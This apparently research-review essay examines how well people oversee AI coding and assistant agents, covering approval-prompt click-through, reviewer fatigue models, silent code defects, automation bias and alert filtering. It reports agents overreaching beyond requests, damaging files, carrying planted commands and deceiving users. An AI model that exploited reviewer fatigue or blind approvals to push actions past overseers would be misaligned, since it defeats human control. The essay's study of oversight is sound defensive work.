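Nobody outside Anthropic seems to have repeated the experiment. Willison has asked for independent confirmation, but mostly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Two smaller studies from 2026, in which people had to approve or refuse an agent's actions, both found much higher detection rates.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks. The other 7 went beyond them, and included buying a $25 lounge pass and reading the user's bank transactions. One group of 34 people had to allow or deny every action.

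In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke a rule the user had set. Twenty of the volunteers saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action.

| Who reviewed | Share of actions that were bad | Bad actions refused | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
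| 34 people outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| 20 volunteers with a conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |

People in the two smaller studies also had nothing at stake, so the artificial setting alone can't explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly. More likely, people in the smaller studies did better because bad actions were common, which gave them a reason to read each request. Judging requests was also their only task, whereas Anthropic's testers had coding to do. And Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, which is easier to judge than a shell command.

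In those respects, a long coding session is more like Anthropic's experiment. Someone who checks a short list of plainly described purchases and messages is more like Yan's participants, and might refuse half or more of the dangerous ones. Reviewers also refuse harmless actions. At the rates in the last row, a person who reviewed 1,000 actions, 5 of them dangerous, would stop about 2 of the dangerous ones and refuse about 83 harmless ones.

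The measured catch rate also depends on which actions a study counts as errors. In Yan's group, 79% refused to let the agent post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% refused to let it call the airport to confirm the flight. The study counts the call as overreach because nobody had asked for it, though many people might welcome it. Excluding the call raises the group's refusal rate from 60% to 68%.

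For a separate group of 44 people in Yan's study, a model decided which actions needed human approval. It flagged all 7 overreaching actions, and people then approved them 46% of the time. Blocking every flagged action would have stopped all 7, but also 3 actions that the user's tasks required.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested 303 people in a third setting, scenarios where a compromised agent deceived its own user. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary, people rarely noticed.

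### What a 97% approval rate means

The approval rate for permission prompts doesn't show how often users catch dangerous actions. Claude Code's users approve 97% of prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. They may, but a careful user could have the same rate. Suppose two users each get 1,000 prompts, 5 of them for dangerous actions, and each approves 970. One reads every prompt and refuses the 5 dangerous actions plus 25 that they would rather do another way. The other refuses 30 at random and will usually approve all 5 dangerous actions.

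The 39% rejection rate for plans is no better as a measure of safety. Users often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rate doesn't show how many dangerous plans they stop.

Developers' own accounts are more direct evidence of carelessness. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of these developers, 64% said "often" or "very often" for at least one type. The share for individual types ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools, so people seem to adjust their attention to the risk somewhat.

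Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as other developers to often approve some type of action without close review (61% compared with 67%, a difference that could easily be chance). Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

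These answers don't show how many dangerous actions got through, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general. But people have little reason to exaggerate their carelessness to a researcher, so the true share may well be higher.

Code review records suggest the same. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analyses 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 people who reviewed it repeatedly. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which makes it less likely that reviewers had simply become more lenient about all code. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, so it is also less likely that the changes had become smaller and easier to check. The analysis can't rule out that reviewers had learned which changes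 were safe, because it doesn't count the bugs they missed.

The 97% also covers only the prompts that people saw. Anthropic says that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. It also says that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice is nearly the same. It isn't clear whether those are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules, so either about half or about a quarter of all users had a rule that broad. The share was growing by roughly 5 points every five weeks.

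Rules that let commands skip the prompt reduce the share of dangerous commands that a person catches, because nobody can refuse a command they don't see. If half of the dangerous commands skip the prompt and the user refuses 13.6% of the rest, the user stops only 6.8% of all dangerous commands.

### Harm in flagged sessions

For its other comparison, Anthropic examined real Claude Code sessions between May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data for training and analysis. A model gave each session two grades from 0 to 10, one for the severity of the harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Overwriting a scratch file that the user could restore scored 0 for severity, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored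 10.

Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic reports a gap at every severity level it tested.

This evidence is useful because the harm was real, but users chose whether to use auto mode in those months, and they may have chosen it for safer work. Anthropic had advised them to use the preview in isolated environments, where an agent is less likely to reach a live database. If users followed this advice, the most dangerous work stayed in manual mode, and manual mode would have had more serious accidents even if both kinds of review were equally good.

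The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions it flagged in each mode. In an invented example with 100,000 sessions in each mode, if the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, then 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but more harmful sessions. Other numbers would make auto mode's advantage larger than the percentages suggest. Auto mode sessions may also have been longer, in which case the comparison understates its advantage per action.

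A fair test would randomly assign similar tasks to the two modes and grade a sample of all sessions, flagged or not. Anthropic could probably run this test, but it would have to put some users in a mode it believes is less safe.

### Reports of damaged files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 reports of coding agents misusing files, which users and researchers published between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The reports include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused known damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label the whole set and checked its work.

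Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including a few of the same reports, a prompt appeared but didn't show what the command would do to the files. For example, someone who approves "python3 setup.py" authorises whatever code that file contains. Faults in the surrounding software were a factor in 218 reports and mistakes by the model in 168, and some reports involved more than one of these factors.

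In about three-quarters of the cases that involved user review, the user had given up the chance to refuse, so more careful reading would not have helped. It would have helped only a little when the prompt left out the action's effect.

Users were much better at recognising damage once it had happened. Of the users whose reports made clear when they found out, 83% noticed immediately. Even so, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved at least some permanent loss. The 83% is probably too high as a general figure, because people can't report damage they never notice.

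The study also can't provide a detection rate, because hardly anyone complains publicly about a deletion they refused. People who read a clear warning and approved the deletion anyway may also prefer to keep quiet, and Zhong and colleagues have no separate category for them. Anthropic's testers did get a clear warning, and 910 of them approved the action.

### Browser warnings and app permissions

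These findings are consistent with earlier research on security warnings. In the older work that Hossain and colleagues review, few users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. People also accepted consent dialogs without much thought when the dialogs resembled familiar boilerplate. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that repeated warnings receive less attention over time. But how well warnings worked also depended strongly on their design, so the older research doesn't show that people ignore every warning.

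Agent approval prompts are in some ways harder to judge correctly than browser security warnings. A browser usually shows a warning only when it has detected a possible problem, and the warning identifies the problem. In manual mode, Claude Code shows the same sort of prompt for a routine test as for a dangerous deletion, so the user has to work out whether the action is dangerous.

Sometimes the approval prompt doesn't contain the information a person needs to spot a dangerous action. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has built from the raw invoices. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so a person could read the whole prompt and still approve the transfer.

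## Whether expertise helps people find errors

Expertise seems likely to help people find an agent's errors. An accountant who saw the request to send report.csv might ask which columns the file contained, because accountants know how easily raw figures end up in a summary. Someone without that background would have little reason to ask. But knowledge of the subject and experience with agents are different kinds of expertise, and a person may have only one of them.

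### Six small programs

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, such as merging timetable slots or adding up members' charges. A coding agent wrote each program. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent, and run a set of automatic checks. They had to pass those checks before moving on, though the researchers had told them the checks covered only basic functions.

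In two of the six tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed the checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, an error in finished work that passes the visible checks. In the billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds, so if a club charged a member $50 and then refunded it, the program would report a total of $50 instead of zero.

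Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). The rate rose with self-rated Python skill, from 16.7% among the 6 beginners to 39.1% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% among the 7 advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so although experienced users interrupt Claude Code more often, they may not catch more errors.

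The study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, each with two silent defects to find. The beginners found 2 of 12, and the advanced programmers found 8 of 14. Even if every task were independent, the true rates could be from about 5% to 45% for beginners and from 33% to 79% for advanced programmers. The upward trend across all 36 people is unlikely to be chance (p = .041), but its size is uncertain.

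When people missed a defect, they still rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases, and the less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An employer therefore can't count on overseers to ask for help when a task is beyond them. People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking almost a point higher, on average, for the one they caught.

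Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the extra time went to fixing the defect and testing the program again after finding it, so five more minutes would not necessarily have helped those who missed it. The results for individual tasks also show that time isn't enough. In the billing task, people caught 75% of the defects in about 6 minutes on average. In the timetable task, where the program wrongly merged back-to-back classes, people spent nearly 9 minutes but caught only 1 defect in 12.

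### Checks that could not reveal the error

Nearly all participants did some checking of their own. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each of the 71 tasks.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
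| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the person never tested anything specific to the task. Many reran an example that the program already handled, or asked the agent to check its own code. A program that ignores refunds would pass these checks, and would even pass a sensible test that used a cancelled charge. To catch the defect, the person has to test a refund and know what the total should be.

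One participant gave a good example of checking. The task was to merge duplicate tags regardless of capitalization, and this participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case. They wrote a test that did, and the code failed it.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their programs had done. Participants then resolved 51.4% of silent defects in the next three tasks, up from 27.8% in the first three. About 91% did some extra checking in each round, but more of them recognised the defect in the second. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap.

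This may be the best sign in the study that knowledge of an agent's failures helps. People learned specifically that this agent's code could pass the checks and still be wrong. But all of them got the feedback, so practice with the tasks could also explain the improvement. People at work are also unlikely to learn within half an hour which of their approvals were mistakes, since an error such as a wrong total in the accounts may go unnoticed for months.

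### After a visible failure

Before the experiment, the same team interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said that discovering an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it", and resolved to check more. The researchers therefore expected a visible failure to make participants more careful in the next task.

Overall, participants resolved almost the same share of silent defects whether the defects came before the visible failure in a round (38.9%) or after it (40%). But the timing seemed to matter. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect was in the very next task, compared with 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a task with correct code came in between.

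Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people alert and that one success is enough to reassure them. They call this suggestive rather than conclusive because the group with a task in between had only six people.

The fall to 9% is a further reason for doubt, because the rate should have returned to about 39%, where it was before the failure, if the extra attention had simply worn off. Perhaps a success that follows a failure makes people more trusting than they were at the start, but bad luck or harder tasks in a group of six seem at least as likely. The difference survived an adjustment for how hard each task was, but an adjustment can't do much with 11 results when the catch rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks. The counts also disagree slightly, since an overall rate of 40% implies 14 successes in 35 tasks and the two groups add up to 13. One more success in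 the smaller group would double its rate to 18%.

### What experienced developers do

Professional developers try to prevent many errors before they have to look for them. In the summer of 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers, who described setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work later.

One developer called the file of standing instructions the most important asset and kept improving it. Others used the default settings and never looked beyond them. In joint planning, developers divided work into small pieces so that the agent had few decisions to make in each. Some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves and left the rest to the agent. One started doing this after an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, made a different one elsewhere.

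They rarely watched the agent work. Most never made a point of reading its reasoning, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. When something went wrong, two found it hard to redirect the agent, and one of them preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. The researchers think they monitored so little because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes in a few minutes gives people little to watch.

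Developers most often mentioned reviewing the work after the agent had finished. How carefully they reviewed it depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line that would join a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that person's understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Asking the agent to fix a mistake creates more work, because it may also change other parts of the program, and the developer then has to review everything again.

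The developers used four shortcuts to keep up. They treated passed tests as proof, read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it, skimmed summaries and lists of changes, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that it "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, although two agents can easily make the same mistake.

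Dhanorkar and colleagues call these shortcuts necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone can read. That's fair, but the Python experiment makes two of them worrying. Someone who treats a pass as proof will miss every silent defect. And people who trust the agent in unfamiliar areas check least where they are least able to spot a mistake. The interviews can't show how many errors got through, because nobody counted them.

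For *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), Park, Arvi and colleagues watched 19 developers, each with at least three years' experience, use an agent on their own projects for about 40 minutes. They then asked the developers to draw how they had supervised it. The researchers compared the drawings with Thomas Sheridan's framework, in which a supervisor plans, teaches the machine, monitors it, intervenes and learns from the result. The researchers' own version has seven stages.

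| Point in the work | Forms of oversight in the interviews | Stages in the newer framework |
|---|---|---|
| Before the request | Limits set in advance | Update assets, after an earlier task |
| Before the agent starts | Joint planning | Plan |
| While it works | Live monitoring | Monitor, or wait |
| After it finishes | Later review | Review, then teach or fix by hand |

Sheridan's supervisor first made a plan and then translated it into commands. A coding agent can act on the plan as written, so planning and the first round of teaching are now one step. Waiting for the agent is a new step, and some developers used the time to supervise another agent, while one watched YouTube. After reviewing the result, the developer either tells the agent what to change or makes the change by hand, and then reviews again. Developers who learn something useful along the way may write it in a file that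 the agent will read next time.

The framework adds the loops between stages, which explain why effort at one stage affects the next. A vague plan leads to more corrections, and every correction needs another review. Park and colleagues also applied the framework to 102 discussion threads on Reddit. In the first 30, they marked 366 passages about review and 73 about monitoring. This fits the earlier interviews, although people may find review more interesting to write about. Some developers in these threads told the agent exactly which files it could change and what it must leave alone. Others had a second agent criticise the plan.

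The files of lessons are probably the most useful part for people with less experience. If one developer discovers that the agent tends to forget refunds and writes "always test a charge with an equal refund" in the project's instructions, a beginner on the same project benefits without having to discover the problem. The framework describes how developers supervise, but neither the drawings nor the threads show whether those who follow all seven stages find more errors.

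### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Researchers can study the effect of experience in medicine by giving doctors of different seniority the same wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

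| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were correct, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well, so a hospital that evaluated them only on those cases would conclude that experience hardly mattered. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but it still got more than half of the images wrong. The moderately experienced group did only slightly better than the least experienced.

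The experiment probably makes the problem look larger than it would be in a clinic. The "AI" was a simulation, and a real product that was wrong on 30% of images would soon lose its users' trust. The experiment also compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have rated the same 12 images without a suggestion. Some of those images may have been difficult anyway. The difference between the groups is harder to explain by these limitations, since all of them saw the same false suggestions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check independently.

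Training in the use of AI doesn't seem to solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

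Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, and both groups had good advice in three of them. If the whole gap came from the three cases with flawed advice, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points.

All 44 doctors had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. The trial does show that a course of this length leaves people with a serious weakness, even when they are free to ignore the AI, and most employers will offer far less training.

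A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors a similar set of cases, again with errors in three of the six recommendations. Half also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic-light colour based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had the training, so the gain came from the extra information. Unlike the general warnings in a course, the score and colour showed the doctors which cases to doubt.

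A person who overrules an agent too readily will catch its errors but introduce others. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The doctors may have rejected correct answers or asked the wrong questions.

The medical evidence is also about advice, which a doctor can take time to consider and is free to ignore. An agent's user may instead see a finished piece of work, as in the Python tasks, or a request to approve one step out of many. People are probably at least as inclined to defer in those situations, but the medical percentages shouldn't be applied to them.

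### What builders can find in a trace

Builders have another kind of expertise, which is useful once somebody knows that a task has failed. The action trace may run to hundreds of steps, and the failure often becomes visible later than the step that caused it.

This is especially difficult when several agents share a job. Suppose the travel company from the earlier example uses one agent to plan, one to search, one to check the booking and one to pay. The customer writes "4/5", meaning 4 May. At step 2, the planner records this as 5 April. The searcher finds a room for that night, the checker confirms at step 9 that the booking matches the plan, and the last agent pays at step 10. The customer loses money at step 10, but the paying agent did what it was supposed to do.

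*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines failure attribution as the task of automatically finding the cause of a failure. A program receives the record of a failed run and must identify the agent responsible and the step where it made the mistake. To test such programs, the researchers built Who&When, a collection of failure records from 127 multi-agent systems, with notes on where each failure arose. Some of the systems were designed by hand and others by an algorithm.

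It isn't always obvious which step to blame for a failure. In the booking example, an engineer could prevent the failure in two ways. Replaying the run with step 2 corrected would get the customer the right night. Having the checker compare the date with the customer's own message instead of the plan would stop the payment. Blaming the earliest mistake points to the planner, but a builder who also wants to catch other misread requests might do better to improve the checker. A later benchmark, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), evaluates attribution from multiple perspectives.

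Interactive debuggers support this kind of replay. With AGDebugger, for example, a developer can edit an earlier message between agents and rerun the agents from that point.

An agent's own explanation may point to the wrong cause. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues estimated that an agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, while sounding just as confident as when it was right.

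Someone also has to notice a failure before anyone can attribute it. Who&When contains runs that people already knew had gone wrong. A silent defect produces a run that looks successful, so engineers wouldn't learn of it until a customer complained or somebody tested the result. Even engineers who become good at reading traces will still need people who can recognise a wrong answer.

### Which expertise helps

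Knowledge of the subject has the most consistent support as a help in finding errors. Programmers who knew Python better found more silent defects, and radiologists with more experience resisted more false suggestions. Both studies are small, but they concern very different work. Knowing a subject probably helps because it gives people some idea of what could be wrong. They think of testing a refund, or see that an image doesn't fit its rating. Even so, the best group in each study failed on roughly half of the errors, and people may lose this knowledge once they stop doing the work themselves.

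Practice with agents seems to add little by itself. Someone can delegate hundreds of tasks without learning how the agent fails, because they never notice the silent failures. Knowing a specific weakness is more promising. Participants did better after they had seen their own results, and doctors did better when a signal pointed to the doubtful case. Builders could supply much of this knowledge by telling customers, for example, that an agent often misreads dates, which is more useful than advising them to be careful.

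More time and better access to evidence help people who know how to use them. In 35 tasks in the Python study, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of those tasks and fixed it in 26, or 74% of the 35. If every participant had received the right test result and used it equally well, the overall fix rate would have risen from 39% to about 74%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because people who think of the right test are also more likely to understand its result.

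This suggests that the expert doesn't always have to be the person watching. An accountant could write the refund test once, and a beginner could run it after every change the agent makes. That would be much cheaper than having an accountant read all the code, and would work even when everyone is tired. But a test finds only the errors its author thought of, and in the storage case only the office manager was likely to think of the leases.

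## Whether more alerts make agents safer

Showing people more of what an agent does may make it safer up to a point and less safe beyond it, because people already miss many errors. Suppose the travel company's software sends one booking in ten to an employee and lets the rest through. If it sends every booking instead, the employee will receive every wrong date but will have ten times as much to read and may stop reading. When the software escalates few actions, dangerous ones get through mostly because it misclassifies them as harmless, whereas when it escalates many, they get through mostly because tired reviewers approve them.

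### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this trade-off into a formula. The reviewer's reliability *r* is the chance that they stop a dangerous action when they see one. After ℓ reviews, it is

*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*)),

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity, the number of reviews they can do before they start to tire. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews and then loses two percentage points with each further one. Reliability is 90% after 30 reviews, 50% after 50, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

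Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly among them. If this reviewer checks all 100, they catch all the dangerous actions in the first 25 reviews, 59% in the next 40, and 20% in the last 35, or about 56% overall. If a filter instead picks out 30 actions that contain 90% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer is still nearly fresh at the end. They catch 99% of the dangerous actions they see, which is about 89% of all the dangerous actions.

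The benefit depends on the filter. Thirty actions picked at random would contain about 30% of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer would do much better checking everything. Filtering breaks even only if the 30 actions include at least 56% of the dangerous ones. So in this model, fatigue makes extra alerts harmful only if the filter is reasonably good at telling which actions to leave out.

The break-even point stays the same if the reviewer misses things even when fresh, as long as fatigue reduces their catch rate by the same proportion. If the reviewer caught half as many throughout, they would stop 28% by checking everything and 45% with the good filter, and the filter would still need to find 56% to break even.

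Turan's own simulation used 125 coding-agent actions, each with a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, a language model scored the rest, and the filter escalated every action whose score reached a threshold. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 did best when the filter escalated 64% of actions. At that rate, 42% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57% when the filter escalated everything. For a reviewer with twice the capacity, the best escalation rate was 72%.

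These percentages are no guide to how many actions a company should escalate. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and says that the result follows from it. Turan also labelled the 125 actions alone and chose mostly hard ones. Two-thirds of them count as dangerous, so a filter has to escalate a large share of all the actions to catch most of the dangerous ones. In ordinary work, dangerous actions are probably rare, as in the earlier example with 5 in 1,000. The order of the actions may also have affected the result. If the dangerous ones had been spread evenly, the formula would give a miss rate of about 52% at full escalation instead of 57%, so they probably came late in the sequence, when the simulated reviewer was already tired.

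### How fast people tire

A gentler fatigue curve can reverse the conclusion. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) uses one that Cowley and Gale measured in the 1990s on radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' correct recall rate, roughly the share of abnormal cases they caught, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. The last row of the table applies that fall to the example above, assuming the decline was steady.

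| Reviewer | Dangers caught by checking all 100 | Dangers caught by checking 30 that contain 90% of them | Share the filter must find to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turan's formula, capacity 10 | 44% | 77% | 51% |
| Turan's formula, capacity 25 | 56% | 89% | 56% |
| Turan's formula, capacity 50 | 76% | 90% | 76% |
| Radiologists' measured fall | 72% | 69% | 94% |

If a reviewer tires as slowly as these radiologists, even a filter that finds 90% of the dangerous actions makes the agent slightly less safe than reviewing every action would. The filter may still be worth using, because it avoids 70 of every 100 reviews.

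It isn't clear which curve fits agents better. Reading mammograms is a radiologist's job, whereas permission prompts usually interrupt people who are trying to do something else. The refusal rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% to 5%, almost as large a proportional drop as Turan's, but the early and late figures came from different people.

A filter may also help by making bad actions more common among the cases a person reviews, since people seem to look harder when bad actions are common. If 10 of the 100 actions are dangerous and the filtered 30 contain 9 of them, nearly one in three reviewed cases is dangerous instead of one in ten. Turan's formula includes only the number of reviews the person has done, so it may understate the value of a good filter.

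### Disagreement over what is risky

Even a reviewer who isn't tired may approve an action that the filter's designer considers dangerous. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one, and one who was strict about compliance. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Their majority label matched Turan's own 74% of the time.

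The 0.52 figure comes from giving a model three sets of instructions, not from asking three people, so it is a poor estimate of how much real overseers would disagree. It is still plausible that they would, because the set includes installing a software package and releasing code to a test server, which a freelancer might do without hesitation and a bank might forbid. In Yan's experiment, people similarly disagreed with the study about whether an agent could phone the airport without being asked.

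Fatigue is hard to measure because a reviewer who approves a supposedly dangerous action at the end of the day may have stopped reading, or may never have thought it dangerous. To tell which, researchers would need to know how the same person judges similar actions when they are rested.

A deployer also has to decide which actions the filter should flag. A filter tuned to a cautious reviewer would send a pragmatic reviewer dozens of actions they consider safe, and the pragmatic reviewer would probably learn to approve them quickly.

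### Learning to defer

The simplest filter passes a case to a person whenever the machine's confidence is low. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) traces this idea back to at least 1970. Such a filter doesn't account for whether the person would do any better. In 2018, Madras and colleagues proposed learning to defer, in which a system also learns from past decisions how often the person is right about each kind of case. It then gives each case to whichever is more likely to judge it correctly, the person or the machine.

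Suppose an automated reviewer has an 80% chance of judging the office manager's deletion list correctly, and the manager has a 95% chance because they know about the leases. The list should go to the manager. For an obscure shell command, the automated reviewer might have a 90% chance and the manager 60%. A filter that escalates any decision when its confidence is below 95% would send both to the manager. A system that had learned to defer would leave the command with the automated reviewer, since the manager is more likely to misjudge it.

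Most systems that divide cases between a person and a machine treat the person as equally reliable all day. FALCON, built by Zhang and colleagues, also tracks how many cases the person has already handled, so it may send a difficult case to the person in the morning but leave a similar one with the machine in the afternoon. In their model, the person's performance improves a little during a warm-up, then declines slowly, then quickly, and finally levels off. FALCON learns by trial and error to get as many answers right as possible while keeping the person's share of the work within a set range.

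Zhang and colleagues tested FALCON on four sets of images, of everyday objects, colon tissue, mouse bone and scenes that evoke emotions. They scored each system by its average accuracy over every possible division of the work, from all human to all machine. FALCON beat the best rival on each set, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. In further tests on the everyday objects, where every system had trained on the fatigue pattern being tested, its lead was 0.8 points when the person barely tired and 5.0 points when they tired quickly.

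The people in these tests were simulated. They made mistakes at random, so they were as likely to misjudge an easy image as a hard one, and they never recovered from fatigue during a session. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that difficult cases are more tiring in reality. Their test with the radiologists' curve also used simulated people, whose accuracy fell at the same rate as the radiologists'.

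Alves and colleagues, most of whom work for the fraud-detection company Feedzai, address a different limit, which is how many cases each analyst can handle. If one analyst is better than the rest, ordinary learning to defer would send that analyst every case. Their system, DeCCaF, estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case, then finds the best assignment that keeps everyone within a set number of cases. Managers can change those numbers daily as people take time off. The system also weighs errors by how much harm they do, since a missed fraud usually does more harm than a false alarm.

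In tests on synthetic bank account applications, with nine simulated analysts and one classifier, DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an existing learning-to-defer method in five of six scenarios. In the sixth, where false alarms were penalized least and the first screening raised fewer alerts, it did no better than assigning cases at random.

Alves and colleagues warn that the best analysts may get the hardest cases, make more mistakes as a result, and look worse in their performance reviews. They suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare people fairly and to notice when their accuracy changes.

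Neither system involved agents, and both need past cases with known right answers. A bank eventually learns whether an account was fraudulent, but it may never become clear whether "clear out the old files" allowed an agent to delete a particular folder. A system trained on hurried approvals would learn to treat mistaken ones as correct. It would be easier to have agents take a reviewer's workload into account, for example by saving less urgent questions for the morning.

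### Alerts in clinics

Hospitals have far more experience with alerts than users of agents do. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians' software showed them nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and over 300,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They typically accepted about a fifth of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

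The researchers compared two explanations of alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people get more information than they can sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which they respond less and less to an alert as it repeats.

They found some evidence of overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders didn't decline over time.

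If each extra reminder lowers the acceptance rate by 30%, adding one can reduce the total number accepted. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. If a fourth reminder lowers the acceptance rate to 14%, the clinician accepts 0.56 per visit, slightly fewer than before. The effect resembles the one in Turan's model, but the 30% figure comes from real clinicians.

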